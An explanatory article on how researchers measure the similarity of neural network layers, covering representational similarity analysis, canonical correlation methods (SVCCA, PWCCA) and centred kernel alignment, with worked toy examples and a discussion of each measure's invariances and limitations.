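# Measuring the similarity of neural network layers, and what interpretability research can conclude from it

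## What is compared when two layers are compared?

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Each position in that list is a neuron, and the number at that position for a particular input is the neuron's activation. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds one score per category, such as "cat" or "lorry". The neurons in between have no labels, because training determines what they respond to and nobody chooses it in advance.

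Research on representational similarity measures how alike two layers are, whether they belong to different networks or sit at different depths of the same one. Researchers run the same inputs through both, record the activations, and apply a formula that returns a single score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), lists uses that include studying how networks change during training, how extra width or depth affects them, and how networks trained with labels differ from those trained without.

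Interpretability researchers try to explain what goes on inside trained networks, and they want to know whether an explanation of one network will hold for another. Networks that start training from different random weights often perform about equally well. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether such networks have learned largely the same features or "radically different sets of features that happen to perform similarly". If the features are the same, an explanation of one network has a fair chance of holding for the next, but otherwise each network needs its own. A similarity score looks like an easy way to find out, since it requires only recorded activations and no theory of what they mean.

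The neuroscientist Alex Williams, in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, argues that such scores matter only to the extent that they point towards computational mechanisms. He draws on kidney research from the 1960s, which found that the thickness of the kidney's inner region correlates closely with a species' ability to concentrate its urine. The correlation was useful because it helped confirm how the kidney concentrates urine.

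### The representation matrix

A layer with D neurons produces D activations for each input. For N inputs, these activations form an N × D matrix R, with one row per input and one column per neuron. This matrix is the layer's representation. Geometrically, R is a cloud of N points in D-dimensional space, where each input is a point and each neuron is an axis.

The rest of this section uses a toy example in which a layer has two neurons and the inputs are photographs of a cat, a dog and a lorry. The activations are (2, 1) for the cat, (3, 1) for the dog and (2, 4) for the lorry. Plotted as points, they form a triangle in which the cat and dog are 1 unit apart, the cat and lorry 3, and the dog and lorry about 3.2.

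The output of a convolutional layer, the standard kind in image networks of the 2010s, has to be rearranged to fit this format. The layer applies each of its filters at every position of the image, so its output for one image is a stack of grids, one for each filter. Researchers can flatten the stack into one long row. The first layer of the networks that Li and colleagues used has 96 filters on a 55 × 55 grid, so flattening it gives 290,400 columns. Li and colleagues instead counted each filter as one neuron and each position in each image as a separate sample, which gives 96 columns and many more rows.

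Two representations R and R′ of the same inputs cannot be reliably compared by subtracting one from the other entry by entry. If the layers have different widths, the subtraction is undefined. If the widths are equal, the order of the columns is still arbitrary, because renumbering a layer's neurons and reordering their weights to match gives the same network. A layer of 96 neurons has about 10^150 such orderings. Even the best reordering helps only if each neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other. Some neurons may have none, because the second network may spread over several neurons what the first represents with one.

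### Early ways round the missing correspondence

Philosophers encountered this problem before most engineers did. Paul Churchland had proposed that a network captures similarity of meaning by the closeness of its activation vectors. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could tell when two networks shared such a space without first knowing that their dimensions meant the same thing. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied that the distances between the points have to match, but the dimensions do not. For m inputs, each network yields m(m − 1)/2 pairwise distances, and the correlation between the two lists of distances measures how similar the networks are, even if their widths differ.

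Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that sorted colour samples into five colour names. Networks with three to ten hidden neurons (those between input and output) had distance lists that correlated at 0.934 on average. The correlation between hidden layer and raw input was only 0.232, so the networks had not just copied their inputs. But they had all learned the same five labels, and any layer that separates five categories will have short distances within categories and long distances between them, so some of the agreement comes from the task. Agreement across different input formats was less consistent. It was above 0.8 for three of the four formats in a first experiment, but only about 0.3 between the two formats in a second. Laakso and Cottrell attributed the lower figure to shorter training.

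Neuroscientists developed much the same method to compare computer models with brain recordings. A direct comparison requires matching units of the model to recorded cells or voxels (small cubes of tissue in a brain scan). Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues avoided this matching in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) by reducing each system to a table of how much its responses differ between each pair of stimuli, then comparing the tables. They used this method, RSA for short, to relate scans of the human visual system to computational models of varying complexity.

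Li and colleagues tested whether individual neurons in one network have counterparts in another. They trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each from a different random starting point. For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

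Li and colleagues suggested that two networks may use different numbers of filters for the same features, such as six for faces in one and five in the other, which leaves one filter without a match. To test this, they predicted each neuron of one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that limited the number of neurons in each sum. Sums averaging 4.7 neurons gave good predictions in the first layer, as did sums averaging 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but not the axes within them. The evidence for this is much weaker from the third layer on, where predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons they did not fully understand.

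### Which differences a measure ignores

These methods differ in which changes to a representation affect the result. Rotating one of the point clouds does not affect a comparison of distances, but it does affect neuron-by-neuron matching. A similarity measure m is invariant to a group of transformations if m(R, R′) = m(φ(R), φ′(R′)) for every φ and φ′ in the group, that is, if transforming either representation, or each in its own way, never changes the score. The measure therefore treats two representations that differ only by such a transformation as the same.

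Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of transformations that matter in practice. The table shows what one transformation from each group does to the representations of the cat, the dog and the lorry.

| Transformation | Formula | Cat, dog, lorry afterwards | Distances | Angles seen from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | RP, where P reorders columns | (1, 2), (1, 3), (4, 2) | same | same |
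| Rotation or reflection | RQ, where QᵀQ = I | (−1, 2), (−1, 3), (−4, 2) | same | same |
| Uniform scaling | aR, where a > 0 | (4, 2), (6, 2), (4, 8) | all doubled | same |
| Translation | R with a vector b added to every row | (7, 1), (8, 1), (7, 4) | same | changed |
| Invertible linear | RA, where A has an inverse | (20, 1), (30, 1), (20, 4) | changed | changed |
| Affine | RA with b added to every row | (25, 1), (35, 1), (25, 4) | changed | changed |

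With two neurons, a permutation swaps the horizontal and vertical axes. A rotation turns the points about the origin. The table shows a quarter turn, but at most other angles each new neuron is a mix of both old ones. Uniform scaling resizes the drawing by the same factor in every direction. Translation slides the triangle without changing its shape, but the angle between cat and dog, measured from the origin, shrinks from about 8 degrees to about 1. An invertible linear transformation can stretch the drawing unevenly or shear it. In the table it stretches the first neuron's axis tenfold, and the cat, which was nearest the dog, is now nearest the lorry. An affine transformation combines a linear transformation with a translation.

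The groups are only partly nested. Permutations are a special case of orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections). Orthogonal transformations and uniform scalings are both special cases of invertible linear transformations, and the affine group contains all of these. But neither orthogonal transformations nor uniform scalings contain the other, so a measure can be invariant to one and not the other. The plain form of Procrustes distance is unaffected by rotation but changes with scale, and the average correlation between matched neurons does the reverse.

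Researchers disagree about how much a similarity measure should ignore. Raghu and colleagues, who proposed a variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) for comparing networks, argued for ignoring all invertible linear transformations, because a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo any of them and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a similarity measure for networks, replied that such transformations affect training. They also objected that when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, a measure with this invariance treats all full-rank representations as equivalent. The toy case has a similar problem. An affine transformation can carry any triangle onto any other, so a measure with affine invariance rates all two-neuron layers as perfect matches on these three photographs, unless the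 three points fall on a line. Using more inputs solves the problem, but wide layers need many of them.

Part of the dispute is about the purpose of the score. Williams distinguishes measures of whether one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other from measures of whether both organise that information in the same way. For example, stretching one axis tenfold loses no information but considerably changes how it is organised.

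Rotation is not always harmless either. Klabunde and colleagues describe word representations built so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark". Rotating them makes that axis meaningless. Many layers also end in ReLU, a function that sets each neuron's negative values to zero. Such a layer could not have produced the rotated coordinates in the table. A measure that ignores rotation therefore discards information about what single neurons do.

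Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) say in *The topology and geometry of neural representations* that an ideal description of a brain region would distinguish regions by function while being robust to noise and to individual differences that don't affect the computation. This is a good standard for artificial networks too, but applying it requires knowing which differences affect the computation, and researchers assume an answer when they choose a similarity measure.

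### Representations and outputs

Functional similarity concerns the outputs of networks. It is easier to measure than the similarity of internal layers because each output column has a fixed meaning. If column 3 is the score for "lorry" in both networks, the columns need no alignment. A measure that was invariant to column order would be misleading, because it would equate a network that is certain of "cat" with one that is certain of "lorry". A common functional measure is disagreement, the share of inputs to which two classifiers give different labels.

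Two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. The four networks of Li and colleagues labelled between 58.65% and 58.84% of the test images correctly. The bounds given by Klabunde and colleagues imply that the best and worst of these networks could disagree on as little as 0.2% of the images or as much as 82.5%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes.

Two networks with identical activations in the layer before the last and identical final layers must produce identical outputs, but identical outputs do not imply identical activations. So if the outputs differ and the final layers alone cannot account for it, the representations differ somewhere. Researchers use this to test similarity measures, since a good measure should show a difference in such cases.

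The converse is false, because two networks can produce the same outputs from different representations. If we multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix A, and have the next layer first multiply by the inverse of A, the outputs stay the same on every input, but the representation may be very different. Observed agreement also calls for caution, since two networks may agree on the inputs at hand only because those inputs are easy, and may give different outputs on unfamiliar ones.

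A high similarity score also does not guarantee similar outputs. If we stretch the first neuron's axis tenfold, as in the table, without changing the next layer, that next layer receives very different inputs and may well produce different outputs. A measure that ignores invertible linear transformations would still give the original and stretched layers a perfect similarity score.

### Families of measures

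Klabunde and colleagues define 53 representational and functional measures, and sort the representational ones into six families. Measures built on CCA find weighted sums of each layer's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible with those of the other layer, then average the correlations. Alignment measures, such as Procrustes distance, transform one representation to fit the other as closely as the permitted transformations allow, then score the fit. A third family, which includes RSA and CKA, follows Laakso and Cottrell's idea of building a table for each layer of how similar every pair of inputs is in that layer, then comparing the tables.

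Neighbourhood measures use only the local part of that information, checking whether each input has the same closest neighbours in both layers. Topological measures connect nearby points at a range of distance thresholds and compare the separate pieces or holes that result. This discards exact distances but keeps some of the overall shape. The remaining family consists of descriptive statistics, such as the smallest number of variables needed to describe the point cloud. Researchers compute these for each layer separately and compare the results, so two layers can have the same value even if one puts the cat beside the dog and the other puts it beside the lorry.

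## How do canonical correlation methods work, and where do they fail?

Li and colleagues found that many neurons in one network match no single neuron in another, though some match a weighted sum of a few neurons. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares layers only through weighted sums of their neurons. It finds the most strongly correlated pair of sums, one from each layer, then the next-best pair, and so on. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trace the method's concepts to Camille Jordan in 1875 and Harold Hotelling in 1936. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced it as a way to compare layers in deep networks.

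### From weighted sums to a score

Suppose layers A and B have two neurons each, and the inputs are photographs of a cat, a dog, a lorry and a bus. The first step is to centre each neuron's column of activations by subtracting its average, so that the column sums to zero. The table shows the activations after centring.

| Photograph | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 8 | −6 |
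| Dog | 0 | 2 | −6 | 8 |
| Lorry | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bus | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

No neuron in A has a correlation above 0.56 with any neuron in B. But A1 + A2 and B1 + B2 both equal (2, 2, −2, −2), so the first canonical correlation is 1. Both sums separate the animals from the vehicles.

The second step finds the most correlated pair of sums that are each uncorrelated with the sum already chosen from their own layer. Because each layer here has two neurons, only one sum per layer qualifies, apart from rescaling. These sums are A1 − A2, which is (2, −2, 2, −2), and B1 − B2, which is (14, −14, −2, 2), and they correlate at 0.6. In wider layers, the search continues until the narrower layer has no independent sums left.

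In symbols, let X and Y be the two centred representations. The i-th canonical correlation is

ρᵢ = max corr(Xw, Yv),

where the maximum runs over all weight vectors w and v for which Xw and Yv are uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same layer. The score is the average of the ρᵢ, here 0.8, or the average of their squares, here 0.68. Squaring gives weak correlations less influence.

The canonical correlations can be computed without a search. We replace the columns of X with an orthonormal basis Q_X, a set of perpendicular columns of length 1 that yields the same weighted sums, and do the same for Y. Every weighted sum of length 1 in the first layer is then Q_X u for some vector u of length 1, and every such sum in the second is Q_Y v for some vector v of length 1. The correlation between centred columns of length 1 is their inner product, so we maximise uᵀ(Q_Xᵀ Q_Y)v. The maximum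 is, by definition, the largest singular value of Q_Xᵀ Q_Y, and the other singular values are the other canonical correlations. In the example, dividing the sums and differences by their lengths gives the two bases, and Q_Xᵀ Q_Y is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.6.

The shortcut comes with a geometric picture that reverses the earlier one. Each neuron is now a vector in a space with one axis per input, and a layer is the subspace its neurons span. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two layers' subspaces.

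CCA is invariant to invertible linear transformations. If A is an invertible matrix, the columns of XA are weighted sums of the columns of X, and vice versa, so both matrices span the same subspace and give the same correlations. Centring removes any translation, so CCA is also invariant to invertible affine transformations.

Raghu and colleagues favoured this invariance because the next layer can undo such a transformation. If that layer computes σ(XW + b), with weights W, constants b and a nonlinear function σ, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves its output unchanged.

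### SVCCA and the order in which layers settle

A plain average gives every direction the same weight, including directions in which the activations hardly vary. Raghu and colleagues argued that many of these are noise, and proposed singular vector CCA (SVCCA) to remove them. SVCCA splits each representation into its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variance they explain. It keeps the top components that together explain 99% of the variance, then runs CCA on them.

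Low-variance directions are not always noise, so the choice of threshold matters. The appendix to *SVCCA* keeps enough components for their singular values to add up to 99% of the total. Variance is proportional to the squares of the singular values, so keeping 99% of the variance can select a different number of components. In layer B above, the animal–vehicle direction accounts for 17% of the sum of the singular values but only 4% of the variance. A threshold of 95% of the variance would discard this direction, even though it is the only one that B shares perfectly with A, and the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

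Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to study how layers change during training. They trained a convolutional network and a residual network (in which blocks of layers add their output to their input) on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. At several points in training, they compared every layer with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final representations first and later layers followed, except for the very top ones. Based on this, they proposed reducing computation by ending updates to the lower layers one after another. For example, the third of ten layers would stop updating after 30% of training. On average over ten runs, this method reduced computation and also seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

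The bottom-up order does not depend on CCA, since comparing a layer with its own later state doesn't require matching neurons between networks. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) found the same order in recurrent networks trained on text. Simple distances between activations also showed it, though with more noise.

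Later work on Pythia, a family of language models, supports part of the finding. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) used a measure based on dictionaries fitted to each layer's activations and found that only the first two layers settled before the end of training, both during the last third. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tracked properties of single layers, such as entropy, and found that the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase while the middle layers changed most. Early layers therefore seem to settle first, but most of the network keeps changing in these models, so there would be much less to gain from freezing layers.

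In a second experiment, Raghu and colleagues tested whether the directions SVCCA finds matter for the network's accuracy. They ran SVCCA on two convolutional networks with different random starting weights, then restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 directions SVCCA ranked highest. Without retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512 dimensions. They had to keep far more than 25 neurons to match that accuracy, whether they chose neurons at random or chose the most active ones. This is better evidence than a similarity score alone because they changed the network and measured the effect.

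### PWCCA and networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues found that many of the individual correlations behind the average were still changing after the network's performance had levelled off. They compared a layer early in training with the same layer at the halfway point, and followed the 100 directions that correlated best and the 100 that correlated worst. The best stayed stable, while the worst soon stopped correlating with the layer during the rest of training. They interpreted the unstable directions as noise that the network does not need.

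Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer. Let hᵢ be the i-th weighted sum that CCA finds in the first layer, scaled to length 1, and let zⱼ be the column of activations of neuron j in that layer. The weight of the i-th correlation is

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|, divided by the total over all i,

and the score is Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ. Because the weights come from the first layer only, swapping the layers can change the score. With A first, the sum and the difference get equal weight and PWCCA gives 0.80. With B first, the difference gets five-sixths of the weight and PWCCA gives 0.67.

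*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the inner products and correlations in PWCCA are squared, it becomes the share of variance in the first layer that a linear regression on the second can explain, provided the first layer is no wider than the second. This helps explain PWCCA's asymmetry, since predicting layer A from layer B is a different task from predicting B from A.

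PWCCA also lacks CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations, because rescaling a neuron's activations in the first layer changes PWCCA's weights. Klabunde and colleagues list it as not invariant even to rotation, and the formula for the weights supports this, although *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) groups it with CCA as invariant to all invertible linear transformations.

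Morcos and colleagues tested PWCCA on artificial layers of 200 neurons that shared between 20 and 199 directions, with noise in the rest. As the number of shared directions fell, the plain average increasingly underestimated the shared structure. PWCCA remained fairly accurate, and SVCCA fell between the two. The test favoured PWCCA because Morcos and colleagues made the noise weaker than the signal, a choice they defended as typical of real networks.

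They then asked whether networks that learn a general rule resemble each other more than networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, and five more on the same images with one shared set of shuffled labels. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so a network can only memorise them. Both groups reached a training loss near zero.

In early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In later layers, the generalising networks were clearly more similar to each other than the memorising ones were, though still far from identical. The memorising networks resembled each other no more than they resembled the generalising ones, even though they had learned identical labels. At the output, networks within each group agreed closely on the training images, but only the generalising networks did so on test images. Plain CCA and SVCCA showed the same broad pattern,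 but simple distances between activations did not, so this result depends on a measure that can align the layers.

Wider networks were also more similar. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks with layer sizes from a quarter to seven times the standard, and the average PWCCA distance (one minus the score) fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 as width increased. In untrained networks it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect comes from training. The distance between networks correlated with their test accuracy at −0.96, and Morcos and colleagues suggested that it could predict accuracy without test data. But greater width may raise both accuracy and similarity, so the correlation does not show that the distance could be used to predict which of two groups of the same width is more accurate.

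Another experiment compared 200 networks of one design, trained with various learning rates (the size of each training step). The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, although all had similar training loss. Earlier work had found nearly the same clusters by measuring how well networks withstand the deletion of filters. That agreement is reassuring because the deletion test does not use CCA.

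### When a layer is as wide as the number of inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that similarity measures that ignore invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish between some representations. Their Theorem 1 concerns two representations X and Y of the same N inputs in layers of p neurons. Both have rank N, meaning that no input's row is a weighted sum of the other rows, so p must be at least N. If a similarity measure s stays the same when any invertible linear transformation is applied to its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every representation Z.

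The proof constructs a transformation that turns X into Y:

1. The N rows of X are independent vectors in a space of p dimensions. Add p − N more rows that are independent of each other and perpendicular to all the rows of X. The result, M_X, is a square matrix with independent rows, so it has an inverse.
2. Extend Y in the same way to get M_Y.
3. Let A = M_X⁻¹M_Y. This matrix is invertible, and M_X A = M_Y.
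4. The first N rows of that equation are XA = Y. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

The proof does not depend on what the network has learned, so a layer of random numbers gets the same score as a trained layer if both have full rank.

For CCA the threshold is one neuron lower, because centring removes one dimension. Columns of four numbers that sum to zero form a three-dimensional space, so three independent neurons span it. Suppose we add a third neuron to each layer in the example, with centred activations (1, −1, −1, 1) in A and (1, 1, 1, −3) in B. Both layers now span the whole space, so all three canonical correlations are 1, and so is the score. Any other two layers of three independent neurons would also score 1 on four photographs. Only one layer needs to be this wide. If B keeps its original two neurons, all its weighted sums still lie in the space that A spans, so the score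 is again 1.

Some perfect correlations are guaranteed even at smaller widths. Two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space must share at least a line, and *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) applies the same reasoning to larger subspaces. If layers of D and D′ independent neurons see N inputs, and D + D′ exceeds N − 1, then at least D + D′ − (N − 1) of the canonical correlations equal 1 whatever the layers contain. In the original two-neuron example this number is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the first correlation had to be perfect. Two layers of 512 neurons compared on 1,000 images would have at least 25 such correlations. The remaining correlations can also mislead, since CCA generally overestimates correlations substantially unless the samples far outnumber the dimensions, according to *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample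 support* (2016).

Convolutional networks easily reach these widths. One network that Kornblith and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 96 filters in its first layer. Flattening their output on a 32 × 32 image gives 98,304 columns, almost twice the number of training images. When Morcos and colleagues compared generalising and memorising networks, they avoided this by averaging each filter's output over all positions, which left at most 512 columns per layer.

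SVCCA helps if it keeps few components relative to the number of inputs. PWCCA does not help, because when every correlation is 1, any weighted average of them is also 1.

### The objection from training

More inputs would solve the problem of width, but they would not address Kornblith and colleagues' other objection, that invertible linear transformations affect training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts weights step by step to reduce error. In linear models, it learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If training stops early, or if many solutions fit the data, the scale of the inputs affects which solution the network reaches. Rotating the inputs makes no such difference in linear models, or in networks whose random starting weights favour no direction.

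Scale also carries information that networks have in common. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with different starting weights develop similar large principal components, which mostly determine the distances between inputs. Because CCA ignores scale, it cannot distinguish a pair of networks that share only their large components from a pair that share only their small ones.

Under Williams's distinction, this objection is strong against measures of how networks organise information but weaker against measures of what information a layer carries, because a linear readout can rescale any direction, however small.

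### Where CCA remains defensible

CCA is a reasonable choice when the inputs far outnumber the neurons and you want to know whether two layers contain the same information up to a linear transformation. Width seems to matter in practice. In a layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, CCA did poorly on convolutional networks but well on Transformer encoders (networks that process text), which they compared on 75,804 words and word fragments.

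Ignoring linear transformations is also sometimes the right choice. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* considers teleportation, which rescales individual neurons and adjusts the weights to compensate, so the network still computes the same function. CCA gives the original layer and its rescaled copy a perfect score, while linear CKA generally does not, because it ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

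*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) covers a more general case, which includes many classifiers and language models. These models turn an input x into a final activation vector f(x), called an embedding, and have a vector g(y) for each possible output y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If two models whose embeddings have the same number of dimensions give identical probabilities on all inputs, and their vectors use every dimension, then their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear transformation. This is because the logarithm of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Enough independent ratios determine the embedding, and the two models agree on all the ratios. CCA therefore correctly gives their final layers a perfect score.

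The guarantee requires two models to give exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained networks are unlikely to do. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence while their embeddings remain far from any linear match. Their construction reassigns the vectors g(y) among the outputs, then makes them so long that both models put almost all the probability on the same answer. The researchers also found that trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with similar performance can have substantially different representations. A low CCA score between two final layers is therefore weak evidence that the networks behave differently.

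## How does centred kernel alignment work, and what does it weight?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of relations among the inputs, one for each layer, as Laakso and Cottrell's method does. It keeps the scale of each direction in a layer, which CCA discards.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the general form of this idea. Klabunde and colleagues define it by two functions that the researcher is free to choose. An inner function s_in compares two inputs within one layer, and fills a table S with entries Sᵢⱼ = s_in(Rᵢ, Rⱼ), where Rᵢ is the activation vector of input i. An outer function s_out then compares the two tables:

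m(R, R′) = s_out(v(S), v(S′)),

where v lists the N(N − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal. The entries above the diagonal only repeat these.

Laakso and Cottrell used distance as the inner function and correlation as the outer one. The neuroscientists who named the method used the Pearson correlation between activation vectors as the inner function and Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the entries, as the outer one. The inner function determines which transformations leave the score unchanged. Rotating the point cloud preserves distances but generally changes correlations between activation vectors, because correlation subtracts each vector's average over neurons, and a rotation changes that average.

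The two-neuron layers A and B from the CCA example show that the outer choice matters too. The table lists the squared distance and the inner product for each pair of photographs.

| Pair | Squared distance in A | Squared distance in B | Inner product in A | Inner product in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 8 | 392 | 0 | −96 |
| Cat–lorry | 8 | 136 | 0 | −16 |
| Cat–bus | 16 | 80 | −4 | 12 |
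| Dog–lorry | 16 | 80 | −4 | 12 |
| Dog–bus | 8 | 136 | 0 | −16 |
| Lorry–bus | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine between the two columns of squared distances (their inner product divided by the product of their lengths) is 0.63, which looks like moderate similarity. But their Pearson correlation is −0.34 and their rank correlation is −0.43, since the cat and dog are furthest apart in B but among the closest pairs in A. The cosine can't be negative here because distances are never negative. An RSA score therefore means little unless the researcher states both functions.

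### Building CKA from Gram matrices

Linear CKA uses inner products instead of distances. Let X and Y be two representations of the same n inputs, with every column centred. Their Gram matrices are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the centred activation vectors for inputs i and j. It is positive when the two inputs' activations deviate from the mean in roughly the same direction, and negative when they deviate in roughly opposite directions.

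To compare the Gram matrices, we multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The diagonal entries are 4, 4, 4, 4 for A and 100, 100, 4, 4 for B, and their products add up to 832. The products of the other entries add up to −192, so the total is 640.

The same total can come from the neurons. Kornblith and colleagues point out the identity

Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and ‖·‖² the sum of its squared entries. The second step holds because moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged, and tr(YᵀXXᵀY) is the sum of squares of YᵀX. Each entry of YᵀX is the inner product of one neuron in the first layer with one in the second. In the example these are 16, −8, −8 and 16, and their squares again add up to 640. So a comparison of how two layers relate the inputs is also a comparison of every neuron in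 one layer with every neuron in the other.

Dividing the total by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Its general form is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the averages from the rows and columns of a matrix, and 1 is a column of ones. K and L may also hold other similarity functions, called kernels. With inner products, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the neurons of the two layers, so a value of zero rules out only linear relations. Certain nonlinear kernels give a stronger guarantee, that a true value of zero implies full independence.

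HSIC grows when we multiply a layer by a constant. CKA removes that dependence:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

For A and B this is 640 / (11.3 × 200.2), or 0.28. The score lies between 0 and 1, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it as essentially a measure of the angle between two Gram matrices. Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations does not change their Gram matrix, since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ for any orthogonal Q, so linear CKA does not change either. Other invertible linear transformations can change it, so the theorem that made CCA useless for very wide layers does not apply.

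The formula predates its use on neural networks. When the kernel is an inner product, it equals the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) dates the alignment of Gram matrices in machine learning to 2001 and credits a 2012 paper with showing why centring matters in practice.

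Without centring, adding 10 to every activation in A and B raises the score from 0.28 to 0.97. The distances stay the same, but every inner product becomes a large positive number. Layers that end in ReLU are prone to this problem because their activations are never negative and so have positive averages.

### The same measure under two names

Centring also removes most of the difference between RSA and CKA. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, starts from the relation between squared distances and inner products:

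Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

Centring the rows and columns removes the first term, which depends only on the row, and the second, which depends only on the column. This leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix, and the factor of −2 cancels when we take the cosine between two such tables. Linear CKA is therefore equivalent to RSA that uses squared distances, centres the tables, and compares them with a cosine. For A and B, centring lowers the cosine from 0.63 to 0.28. This equivalence does not cover RSA with rank correlations, which Williams set aside as hard to analyse.

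Without centring, the cosine between two layers' squared distances has a minimum above zero. Suppose one layer places three inputs at positions 1, −1 and 0 on a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The two sets of positions are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. But the squared distances between the inputs are 4, 1 and 1 in the first layer and 0, 9 and 9 in the second, and their cosine is 1/3. Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives a lower uncentred score. He does not recommend centring for every use of RSA, and calls for more work on the question.

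### CKA as CCA weighted by variance

Splitting the Gram matrices into eigenvectors shows how CKA relates to CCA. Let uᵢ be the eigenvectors of K, each of length 1, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let vⱼ and μⱼ be those of L. Each eigenvector is the pattern that one principal component traces across the inputs, and its eigenvalue is proportional to the variance of that component. Kornblith and colleagues show that

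mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p,

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²),

where p is the width of the narrower layer. Both formulas add up the squared agreement between every pair of components. CCA counts all pairs equally, while CKA multiplies each by the variance of both components. Unlike PWCCA, CKA gives the same score if we swap the layers.

In A and B, the animal–vehicle direction has eigenvalue 8 in both layers and a perfect correlation, so it contributes 8 × 8 × 1 = 64 to the numerator of 640. The other direction has eigenvalues 8 and 200 and a correlation of 0.6, so it contributes 8 × 200 × 0.36 = 576. The animal–vehicle direction is the only one the two layers share perfectly, but it makes up only a tenth of the numerator, which is why CKA gives 0.28 where mean CCA gave 0.8.

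A cleaner case separates the two measures completely. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be three centred columns over four inputs, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. For instance, u₁ might separate animals from vehicles, u₂ photographs taken by day from those taken at night, and u₃ close-ups from distant shots. Three layers combine them as follows:

- X = [10u₁, u₂]
- Y = [10u₁, u₃]
- Z = [10u₃, u₂]

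X and Y share their large component, and X and Z share only their small one. Rescaling X to X′ = [u₁, u₂] keeps both components but makes them equally large.

| Pair | What they share | Mean CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | the large component | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| X and Z | the small component | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| X and X′ | both, at different scales | 1 | 0.71 |

CCA finds one perfect correlation and one of zero both for X and Y and for X and Z. In CKA, the shared component contributes 100 × 100 to the numerator for X and Y and 1 × 1 for X and Z, and the denominator is 10,001 for both pairs. A tenfold difference in activation therefore produces a hundredfold difference in variance and a ten-thousandfold difference in weight.

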